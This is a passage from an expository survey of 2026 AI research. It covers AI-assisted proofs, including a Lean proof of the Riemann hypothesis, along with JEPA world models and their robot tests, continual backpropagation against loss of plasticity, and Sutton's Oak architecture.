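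By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, written largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

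Outsiders have checked only part of this. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

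Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier batch of OpenAI results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

The most important of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. It says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it gives much better estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's model produced an argument for a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Number theorists have been working to understand the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI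 Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The argument combines well-known ideas in a surprising way and introduces no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected a proof to need some.

Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had developed it with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean long. Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have formal proofs of their own reliability. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. The 7/8 result is therefore also true, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's argument for it is valid.

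These results are strong evidence that language models can help find new mathematics, but weaker evidence about machines learning alone. OpenAI says almost all of its October results came from a single prompt, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role in many rounds of work with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The AI companies have disclosed little about how they got their results, so nobody outside them can tell how much came from practice on checkable problems, or whether a base model with enough tries would have found the same proofs.

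It is also not yet clear whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea or a very large combination of old ones. Claude's attempts to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish them. He expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument soon.

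## JEPA: learning a world model from video

The mathematical results of 2026 came from models that had learned mostly from text. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun thinks language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In November 2025 he left Meta, after twelve years as its chief AI scientist, to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

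In 2022 LeCun proposed a design for machines that learn by watching, the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. ("Embedding" is another word for a learned representation.)

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A model could learn from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but many pixels are unpredictable. Suppose a leaf moving in the wind is equally likely to make a certain pixel black (0) or white (1). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Its squared error is always 0.25, however well the model predicts the rest of the scene.

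A JEPA predicts a representation of what comes next. An encoder E turns each piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor P works from one list to another. If x is what the model sees and y is what it has to predict, training lowers

L = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual representations. For planning, P also receives an action.

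Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so the encoder can leave out the leaf and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball. MuZero's learned model also left out irrelevant detail, but it relied on rewards and game results to determine what was relevant. A JEPA can learn from any video, without rewards or labels.

### Why the encoder collapses, and four remedies

An encoder that can leave out the leaf can also leave out everything else. Suppose E outputs (0.3, 0.7) for every frame, and P always predicts (0.3, 0.7). The loss is exactly 0, the lowest possible, but the representation contains no information about the video, which is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the features still vary but mostly repeat each other, so a list of a thousand numbers may contain only a few numbers' worth of information. A language model doesn't have this problem,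 because its targets are words that training can't change.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the search for remedies to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". One remedy, contrastive training, pulls together the representations of two crops of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs, so the model cannot give every image the same representation. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images in a batch, from 32,640 pairs for 256 images to 523,776 for 1,024.

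Another approach computes the targets with a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. Gradient descent adjusts only the main encoder. After each step, every weight w̄ in the copy moves slightly towards the matching weight w in the main encoder, for example by

w̄ ← 0.99·w̄ + 0.01·w

If w jumps from 1 to 2, w̄ moves only from 1 to 1.01, so the main encoder can't quickly move its own target towards a constant. This usually works, but it takes careful tuning, and a constant output would still have zero loss.

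VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, adds a penalty to the loss for any feature that varies too little across a batch, and another for features that are correlated with each other. Uncorrelated features can still be redundant. For example, if one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and another is its square, their correlation is 0, but the second adds no information.

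LeJEPA, from November 2025, constrains the whole distribution of representations. Its penalty, SIGReg, pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Comparing clouds in a thousand dimensions is hard, so SIGReg checks one random direction at a time:

L_SIG = (1/M) · Σ T(Z·u_m)

Z contains the representations in a batch, and u_m is one of M random directions. Z·u_m gives each representation's position along that direction, and T measures how far these positions are from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder has collapsed, all the positions are the same, which is far from a bell curve. The feature and its square don't match the bell curve either, because the square is only ever 0 or 1.

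Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they proved that, under certain assumptions, it gives the lowest error when the tasks the representation will be used for are unknown. SIGReg replaces several tricks with one principle, though people still chose that principle. It takes about 50 lines of code and has one main setting, which balances it against the prediction loss.

In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA for control tasks, and found that a linear formula could not read the positions of objects from its representation. R², the share of the variation in position that the formula accounts for, was 0.00 in every test. Their own model, which also learns to predict recorded actions, kept most of this information without SIGReg. But its success rate at planning fell by 25 percentage points in Push-T, a simulated task where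 an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

### How good features are without labels

LeJEPA learns features from the same kind of photographs as AlexNet, but without labels. A simple classifier trained on these features does need labels, and it gets 79% of ImageNet's test images right.

DINOv3, from Meta, isn't a JEPA in the strict sense, but it also learns by matching representations and uses a slowly changing copy of the network to compute the targets. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights and then froze it. Systems built on the frozen features scored 66.1 on COCO, a test of finding objects, and 63.0 on ADE20k, a test of labelling every pixel by what it belongs to. Both scores beat specialised systems whose features had been adjusted for the task. On tests on whole images, DINOv3 was about as good as models that learned from captions.

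In long training runs with large models, the features describing small patches of an image got worse. More computation helped only after Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a penalty they call Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in a teacher network.

People also took and selected the photographs. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINOv3 was trained on a curated set of 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. These images are a biased sample of what there is to see, which may be why Balestriero and LeCun got better results on galaxies by training LeJEPA directly on galaxy images than by using DINO features.

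### V-JEPA 2: from video to a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied LeCun's idea to over a million hours of video in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid parts of each clip and trained a predictor and an encoder with up to a billion weights to predict the representations of the hidden parts. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produced the target representations.

The model learned its own features, with targets that came from the video itself, but people supplied the videos, the objective and the learning procedure. They also filtered the largest source, a collection of YouTube videos, to resemble existing research data sets. For a smaller model, filtering this source raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.4 points. That was more than the 1.0 point gained by using 22 million videos instead of 2 million, although the two experiments used different collections.

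The features were especially good for recognising and predicting movement. In a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do one second later, the right action was among the model's five best guesses 39.7% of the time (averaged over the kinds of action). The previous best system, with 8 billion weights, scored 27.6%.

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of how its gripper had moved. The videos carried no rewards and no labels for the task or its success. The resulting system plans as follows:

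1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, and the encoder computes its representation.
2. The system samples 800 possible movements and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to the goal's, samples new ones near them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

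The team tested it on robot arms in two labs that weren't in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot actions, and, in one lab, with Cosmos, a world model that generates video.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
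| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each movement, and Cosmos needed four minutes.

These are good results for so little robot data, but people helped more than the table shows. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two extra photographs as goals, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The system planned only one movement ahead and switched between goals after a fixed number of movements, so people had in effect divided the task into steps for it. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

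### When does the representation match the world?

A representation that avoids collapse can still mix an object's position and colour in every feature. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines when LeJEPA recovers the hidden quantities that produce an image, such as the angles of a robot's joints.

Their theorem describes a simplified world. Each hidden quantity z has a bell-shaped distribution, is independent of the others, and changes between observations by the rule

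z′ = ρ·z + √(1 − ρ²)·noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and the noise has a bell-shaped distribution too. If ρ is near 1, z changes slowly. The encoder receives only images, which may depend on z in a very complicated way. Klindt and colleagues proved that the best possible LeJEPA representation is then the list of hidden quantities itself, apart from a rotation or reflection. A simple linear formula can recover each one.

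The proof works because straight relationships are easier to predict than curved ones. In this world, a feature proportional to z has a correlation of ρ with its own next value, while a feature based on z² has a correlation of ρ², so if ρ is 0.9, the correlations are 0.9 and 0.81. LeJEPA's training favours predictable features, so a feature scores worse if it has any curved part.

They also proved that the bell curve is the only distribution with this guarantee, at least among worlds where the hidden quantities are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each change adds random noise. When the guarantee holds, planning with the representation gives the same plan as planning with the hidden quantities themselves, provided the score given to a plan doesn't depend on direction. A computer checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard results as given.

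The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a representation of the right length, and it doesn't cover how a model learns the effects of actions. Klindt and colleagues proved that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors. But they admit that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's hidden quantities are Gaussian.

They tested the theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a bell curve and made successive angles similar, but never exceeded 0.50 when the data came from an agent pursuing goals. A uniform spread of angles would also break the theorem's condition, although Tech Times describes the first case as exploring the angles evenly.

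The score of 0.50 overstates the failure. It measures how well the true angles predict the representation, but someone using the system would care more about how well the representation predicts the angles. On that measure, the same model scored 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. The goal-directed data also broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the bell curve. The practical problem is still serious, because robots mostly collect data while doing tasks, and those tasks may involve only a small share of the positions they can reach.

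### Brittle models, and better ones

In the same month, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, published a set of tests for world models. LeCun and Balestriero were among the authors, so the poor results for their own kind of model are unlikely to reflect hostility to it. In Push-T, LeWM succeeded 50.8% of the time under the test's normal conditions. A new colour for the agent cut this to 12%, and a new background colour to 6%. (In another test, with starts and goals like those in its training data, LeWM had scored 94%.)

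The model's prediction errors for successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, so researchers can't rely on a low loss as evidence that a world model is ready for use. Similarly, the transformer that predicted orbits did so without learning the law of gravity.

Tech Times suggests that goal-directed training data may explain the brittleness. A simpler explanation is that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore colours that never vary in training. Consistent with this, DINO-WM, which uses an encoder already trained on a huge variety of photographs, fell only from 20% to 18% when the agent changed colour. But it started much lower, so it had less room to fall.

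LeWAM, the October 2026 model by Fu and colleagues, trains the encoder, the predictor and a policy together. The policy learns to propose actions like those in the recorded data, and the world model then improves the proposals, so the planner doesn't have to search through thousands of random actions. On simulated tasks with a lot of physical contact, LeWAM raised average success from LeWM's 28.6% to 89.7%. On four tasks with distant goals, it raised success from 10.9% to 46.2%. It also planned 32 times as fast and has only about 17 million weights.

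Most of LeWAM's success seems to come from the policy. On four tasks, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning. The comparison with LeWM therefore shows the value of adding learned actions to a JEPA more than it shows an improvement in predicting the world.

Fu and colleagues also ran the policy on real robots, again without planning. It completed 30 of 90 attempts. Diffusion Policy, an established method that imitates demonstrations, completed 35, and π0.5, a larger model that combines vision, language and action, completed 26. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The team trained a separate model for each task and left tests with unfamiliar objects and camera angles to future work.

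Other recent models show the same strengths and gaps. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) presents another model called LeWAM. Its representation leaves out visual details that don't affect how things move, but its developers haven't yet applied it to real-world data. *La-JEPA* (November 2026) reports 95.2% success on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulated robot benchmark, but only 56.5% when the scenes vary at random. Training on more tasks didn't make the model more robust. With 50 tasks instead of 20, its success rate in the randomly varied scenes fell to 49.9%.

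Progress in simulation has been fast, since LeWM dates only from March 2026. It is much harder to tell whether real robots are improving faster, because V-JEPA 2 and LeWAM were tested on different tasks.

### The rival approach: generating what the agent will see

Other researchers train world models to generate images. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2025, learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. An agent then learned to obtain diamonds, which can take over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, by practising only inside the model's predictions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a playable world from a written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

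A generative model has to reproduce the picture, so it can't collapse to a constant output without a large error. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind makes a broader argument for generative models in *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026). He argues that the objective should be hard because networks learn the easiest solution that meets it. A classifier can recognise cows by the grass around them, but a model that generates the scene has to generate the cow correctly too. His main evidence is Veo 3, a video generator that can find edges, separate objects and solve simple mazes without specific training for any of them.

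LeCun's side replies that most of the detail is useless for planning and takes a lot of computation to generate. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a shift from reconstructing every detail to learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant. The test of V-JEPA 2 against Cosmos supports the point about computation. Over ten rounds of planning, Cosmos took 240 seconds to evaluate 800 candidate movements, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to evaluate 8,000, making it 150 times as fast per candidate.

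The test is weaker evidence about which approach learns more. Cosmos is a larger model, and V-JEPA 2's developers adapted it for the robot themselves, in what they believe was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. A fair test would give both approaches the same video, model size and computation. Generative models may still prove useful for planning, since Dreamer 4 succeeded at a much longer task than any V-JEPA 2 attempted, although in a game.

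### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's claim is hard to defend if "real intelligence" includes mathematics. Language models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and they have helped mathematicians find new results. No JEPA has done anything comparable. These models also learned by attempting problems and having their attempts checked, so an argument against learning only from text doesn't fully apply to them.

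LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world, but video alone hasn't been enough there either. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 hours of visual experience by the age of four. V-JEPA 2 trained on a data set about 60 times as long, yet it failed in about a third of its attempts to pick up and place a box. The child has also spent those years moving, touching things and seeing what happens, while V-JEPA 2 had 62 hours of robot data. LeCun could reply that a better design would learn more from the same video, but nobody has built one that learns as efficiently as a child.

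The robot results do support the more modest claim that a machine can learn to handle objects without first learning from huge amounts of text. LeWAM did about as well as π0.5 on real robots while using about a thirteenth of the computation for each set of actions. *La-JEPA* reports that its system beat a similar one built on a pretrained language model by 15 points in normal scenes and 20 in varied ones.

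JEPAs and language models can also work together. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This was the best result for a model of its size. The encoder had learned to see without any text, and the language model added the ability to understand and answer questions. If this arrangement keeps working, language models will be one part of a more general system. LeCun, Dupoux and Malik complain that today's models stop learning once they are in use. This is also true of V-JEPA 2, whose weights stay fixed while it controls the arm.

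### AMI Labs

LeCun founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected it to take about a year to produce something that could go into real products, according to Tech Times. The company plans to start with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation.

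Neither the theorem paper nor the benchmark paper of May 2026 lists AMI Labs as an affiliation, and both list LeCun under New York University. Tech Times nevertheless treats the two results as the most important research from LeCun's group since he founded the company. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and LeWAM from four universities. This research supports parts of the idea behind AMI Labs, but it isn't evidence of what the company has built.

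## Continual backpropagation and Oak: learning that continues after training

As with most current systems, people finish training V-JEPA 2 before they use it. A network could in principle keep learning from whatever it encounters in use, because gradient descent doesn't require the number of examples to be fixed in advance. Researchers call this continual learning, and two faults in ordinary networks make it difficult.

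### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network learns something new, it often gets worse at what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and teaching slides from the University of Alberta cite a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen as the original work on it.

A single unit with two weights can show the problem. Suppose it computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and both weights start at 0. It trains first on the input (1,1), for which the correct output is 2, and gradient descent takes both weights to 1. It then trains only on (1,0), for which the correct output is 3. Because x2 is 0, only w1 changes, from 1 to 3. The unit now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one is 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have worked for both examples, but training on (1,0) alone did not penalise the error on (1,1).

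The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples with new ones. If the unit alternates between its two examples, it does reach 3 and −1. But replay needs storage, and rehearsal takes longer as tasks accumulate. If each of 100 tasks takes one hour to learn, and each new task requires another hour of rehearsal for every earlier one, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 hours, compared with 100 without rehearsal.

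### Loss of plasticity

The second fault is that a network trained for long enough may become bad at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is dead units, which output 0 for every input they receive. AlexNet and many later networks use a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose training has left a unit with the sum 2·x1 + x2 − 5, and its inputs always lie between 0 and 1. The sum never exceeds −2, so the unit always outputs 0. The function's slope is also 0 for negative sums, so gradient descent can't change the unit's weights.

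*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of its ability to learn a network loses over a long sequence of tasks. The University of Alberta group, which includes Sutton, made the tasks by pairing up 1,000 ImageNet categories, which gives 499,500 possible pairs. The network might learn to tell cats from houses, and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, a convolutional network made 250 passes through 1,200 small images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder on average, so a falling score means that the network is losing its ability to learn.

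The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse, depending on the learning rate. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%, so the share of mistakes roughly doubled.

A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk by reinforcement learning did even worse. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every time. A reinforcement learner's behaviour determines what data it gets, so the data kept changing even though the robot's surroundings stayed the same.

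Dohare and colleagues found that as plasticity fell, more units died, the weights grew, and the remaining units became more alike. Some popular training methods made the problem worse. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, about 60% of the units died in a test on scrambled handwritten digits. Engineers chose these methods for networks that train once, where they work very well.

More than one laboratory has found loss of plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) describes it as extensively studied in supervised learning and some kinds of reinforcement learning. Its effect on the largest models is less clear. Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks because a systematic study needs thousands of training runs, and one run of a large language model costs millions of dollars. In their test on digits, larger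 networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones. R1-Zero also kept improving through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning after its pretraining, so any loss of plasticity there wasn't severe enough to stop it from learning.

### How continual backpropagation replaces units

Dohare and colleagues reasoned that a new network learns well because its weights are small, random and varied, and that training gradually uses up this variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some back. For each new example or batch, it does the following:

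1. It adjusts all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It updates a usefulness score u for every hidden unit, using u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights.
3. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for example those less than 100 updates old.
4. It picks a very small share of the other units, those with the lowest scores, for replacement.
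5. It gives each replacement random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of 0 so that the change doesn't disturb the network's output.

Suppose a unit's output is 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 2, −1 and 1. Its contribution at that step is 0.5 × (|2| + |−1| + |1|) = 2. A dead unit contributes 0, so its score shrinks by 1% at each update and is below 1% of its old value after 500 updates. The method replaces units slowly, at about one every 200 updates in one experiment with 512 units in a layer.

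Samuel's checkers program also replaced its least useful terms, but it stopped improving once his hand-written list had no useful replacements left. Continual backpropagation doesn't need such a list because its replacements start as random features, which training then shapes. People still supply the photographs, labels, objective and learning procedure.

Networks trained with the method kept their accuracy on the ImageNet tasks. The method also worked in a harder test, in which an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. With standard training, the network's final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 kinds. With continual backpropagation, it was as accurate as the network trained from scratch.

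Two simpler methods also did well on the ImageNet tasks. One adds a penalty for large weights, and the other combines that penalty with small random changes to every weight. With the penalty alone, the network kept getting better at learning new tasks for at least 5,000 tasks. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that earlier learning can speed up later learning. The penalty was less effective on the digits and the walking robot. The experiments are therefore good evidence that loss of plasticity can be overcome, but somewhat weaker evidence that continual backpropagation is the best way to do it.

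These results are almost no evidence about forgetting, because the ImageNet tests never went back to old tasks and the 18-layer network kept training on all its old categories. Yet Sutton thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation make forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The method protects useful units from replacement, but gradient descent can still change their weights, as it did in the example with two weights.

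### The big world hypothesis

Even with both faults cured, a company wouldn't need continual learning if it could train a large enough model on enough data beforehand. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, argues that such training won't suffice. His big world hypothesis, as Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) states it, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore can't represent the best behaviour for every situation.

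A small example shows why such an agent should keep learning. Suppose the true function is y = x², but the agent can only represent straight lines. The best single line for x between 0 and 4 is 4x − 8/3, which is wrong by up to 2.7. If x changes slowly, the agent can do better by refitting its line around the current value of x. Near x = 3 it can use 6x − 9, which is wrong by at most 0.25 for x between 2.5 and 3.5. It has to keep refitting as x changes to stay this accurate.

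One reason to believe the hypothesis is that the world contains other agents. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said that people can't fully model other people, because others' minds are as complex as their own (The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026)). Building bigger agents therefore won't solve the problem, since they will have to deal with one another.

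Researchers usually study the hypothesis by putting an explicit limit on the agent, such as a cap on its number of units. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits can be arbitrary, and instead treats the agent as a program running inside the world, which limits it automatically. Either way, the hypothesis gives a reason for an agent to keep adapting, but doesn't imply that its weights have to change.

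### Oak's cycle of features and skills

Oak, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning. It grew out of *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he developed with Mike Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The plan calls for agents that learn from ordinary experience, without special training sets, and always run the same algorithms.

NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes how the agent would build its own abstractions. Suppose a robot is in a room with a bell on a string:

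1. **Form a feature.** The robot combines features it already has into a new one, such as "the bell is ringing".
2. **Set a subproblem.** It gives itself the task of making that feature come on.
3. **Learn a skill.** It learns a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, which together make up an "option". Here it learns to reach for the string and pull, and to stop when the bell rings.
4. **Learn a model of the skill.** It learns what usually follows, for instance that the bell rings after three seconds and its hand ends up on the string.
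5. **Plan.** It uses the models to compare sequences of skills and picks the one that should bring the most reward.
6. **Keep what helped.** It ranks its features by usefulness, drops the worst and builds the next ones from the rest.

Planning with skills can greatly reduce the number of plans to search. If the robot has four possible movements at each step, there are 4^30, or about 10^18, sequences of 30 movements. If it has five skills that take ten movements each, a plan of the same length is a sequence of three skills, and there are only 5^3 = 125 of those. This helps only if the skills are good, so the quality of the features in the first step matters a great deal.

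That step is also the least developed. The Tech reports that Sutton named two unsolved problems, reliable continual learning and generating new features from existing ones. The first affects most of the cycle, because the robot also has to train its skills and models continually. Sutton told the MIT audience that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he couldn't show them large-scale examples. In a 2025 talk, he rated the parts of Oak from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", according to a blog post by galtay.

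Lenat's AM also built new concepts on earlier ones, but it needed hand-written heuristics to judge them. Oak would judge features by whether they help the agent plan and earn reward, which requires much less knowledge from people. We would need a working system to find out whether Oak would keep producing better features or stall as AM did.

Oak still has a lot of built-in structure. Jake Beck, a researcher who heard the 2025 talk, said on the TalkRL podcast that he found it odd that Sutton warns against building in structure and then proposes so much of it. Sutton can answer that none of the structure is about any particular world, and that convolution, which he accepts, is more specific than anything in Oak. He also thinks the core of such an agent might fit in five pages of code. But Beck has a point, because a cycle of subproblems and skills is a theory about how minds work, and "The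 Bitter Lesson" warns against building in such theories.

### Oak Lab's aims and first results

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, a company founded by the game programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ones, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The lab's long-term goal is to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Cole (2026) explains in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab's algorithms learn from each moment of experience without storing or replaying it.

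The first research post is about telling useful signals from noise. Ordinary gradient descent uses one learning rate for all the weights, so when a prediction is wrong, it also adjusts weights whose inputs have nothing to do with the answer. IDBD, which Sutton published in 1992, gives each weight its own learning rate. It raises the rate when a weight's successive changes keep going in the same direction and lowers it when they keep cancelling out, so weights attached to noise almost stop moving. Sutton and Javed's new version, NetworkIDBD, extends IDBD to neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, in their tests it learned the real pattern where ordinary gradient descent absorbed the noise.

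This is useful for Oak, which needs a separate learning rate for every weight. But it is still far from a trillion-weight agent, and it isn't evidence that such an agent would speed up AI progress. The 20-watt target probably also depends on new hardware. Sutton blames much of today's energy use on computers that constantly move data between memory and processor, and he wants parallel machines that keep the data in place.

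Sutton and Javed also argue that training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model or simulator produces, is "a big mistake". The big world hypothesis may be why: if the world is far more complex than any simulator, an agent trained in one will learn the simulator's simplifications. But the objection can't apply everywhere. Jin (2026) quotes Sutton in a July interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, as regretting that the industry turned to human data after AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown the potential of simulated experience. A Go simulator is exact because the rules fully define the game. Running Absolute Zero's programs likewise gives the true answer. Synthetic data is much riskier for a household robot, whose simulator can only approximate how a wet plate slides.

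Sutton is also helping to collect real experience. His non-profit, Openmind, is working with a Beijing company on a "robot kindergarten", with robots sturdy enough to learn by trial and error for months, which most robots are too fragile to do.

### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik also want agents that keep learning, because they think learning is now "outsourced" to engineers. Sutton relies mainly on reinforcement learning to change this, while Dupoux and colleagues want to combine several kinds of learning under a controller that does the engineers' job.

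System A learns by observing and includes self-supervised methods such as next-word prediction and JEPA. It makes good use of large amounts of data but can't choose what to look at next, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting, usually through reinforcement learning. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many trials.

System A and System B each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact representation and a world model, so that System B needs fewer trials. System A can also supply a curiosity reward, such as a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly. System B can in turn collect better data by acting. For example, if a lamp always comes on when a fan does, watching won't reveal which one controls the other, but pressing each switch will. MuZero already combines the two kinds of learning, although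 its designers fixed how and when it uses each.

System M would make those decisions during use. It would monitor a few internal signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and use them to connect or disconnect the other parts, without processing images or movements itself. For example, when predictions about a new toy are poor but improving, it might keep the robot playing with it. When they stop improving, it might switch the robot to watching somebody else, or to replaying the day's events from memory with its motors off, much as animals seem to do in sleep.

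Dupoux and colleagues propose hardwiring System M's rules as a fixed table of when to explore, plan and act. They admit that this may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school, but argue that a fixed controller can produce even learning from conversation and imagination. To find the table, they suggest imitating evolution, with an outer search that tries different controllers and starting weights and lets each candidate learn over a simulated lifetime. This could take a great deal of computation. If one lifetime takes a day to simulate and the search needs 10,000 of them, it would take 27 years on one machine, or about ten days on a thousand.

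They describe the design as only a blueprint, and they report no experiment with the three systems working together. A hardwired System M would also leave part of the learning to the people who write the table or design the search. But those people would only have to do this once, whereas engineers now have to redesign the training for each new model.

### Can a system with fixed weights adapt?

All these proposals assume that current models can't learn once they are in use. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarizes Sutton's view that language models can't learn on the job, and that a new architecture will therefore be necessary however large they get.

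Taken literally, the claim is wrong. A model's output depends on both its weights and its context, the text it is processing. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it without its weights changing. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this kind of learning in 2020, according to the AI publication Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Several models can now hold 1 to 2 million tokens in context, and 2 million is roughly 25 novels. A model can also save notes outside its context and search them later.

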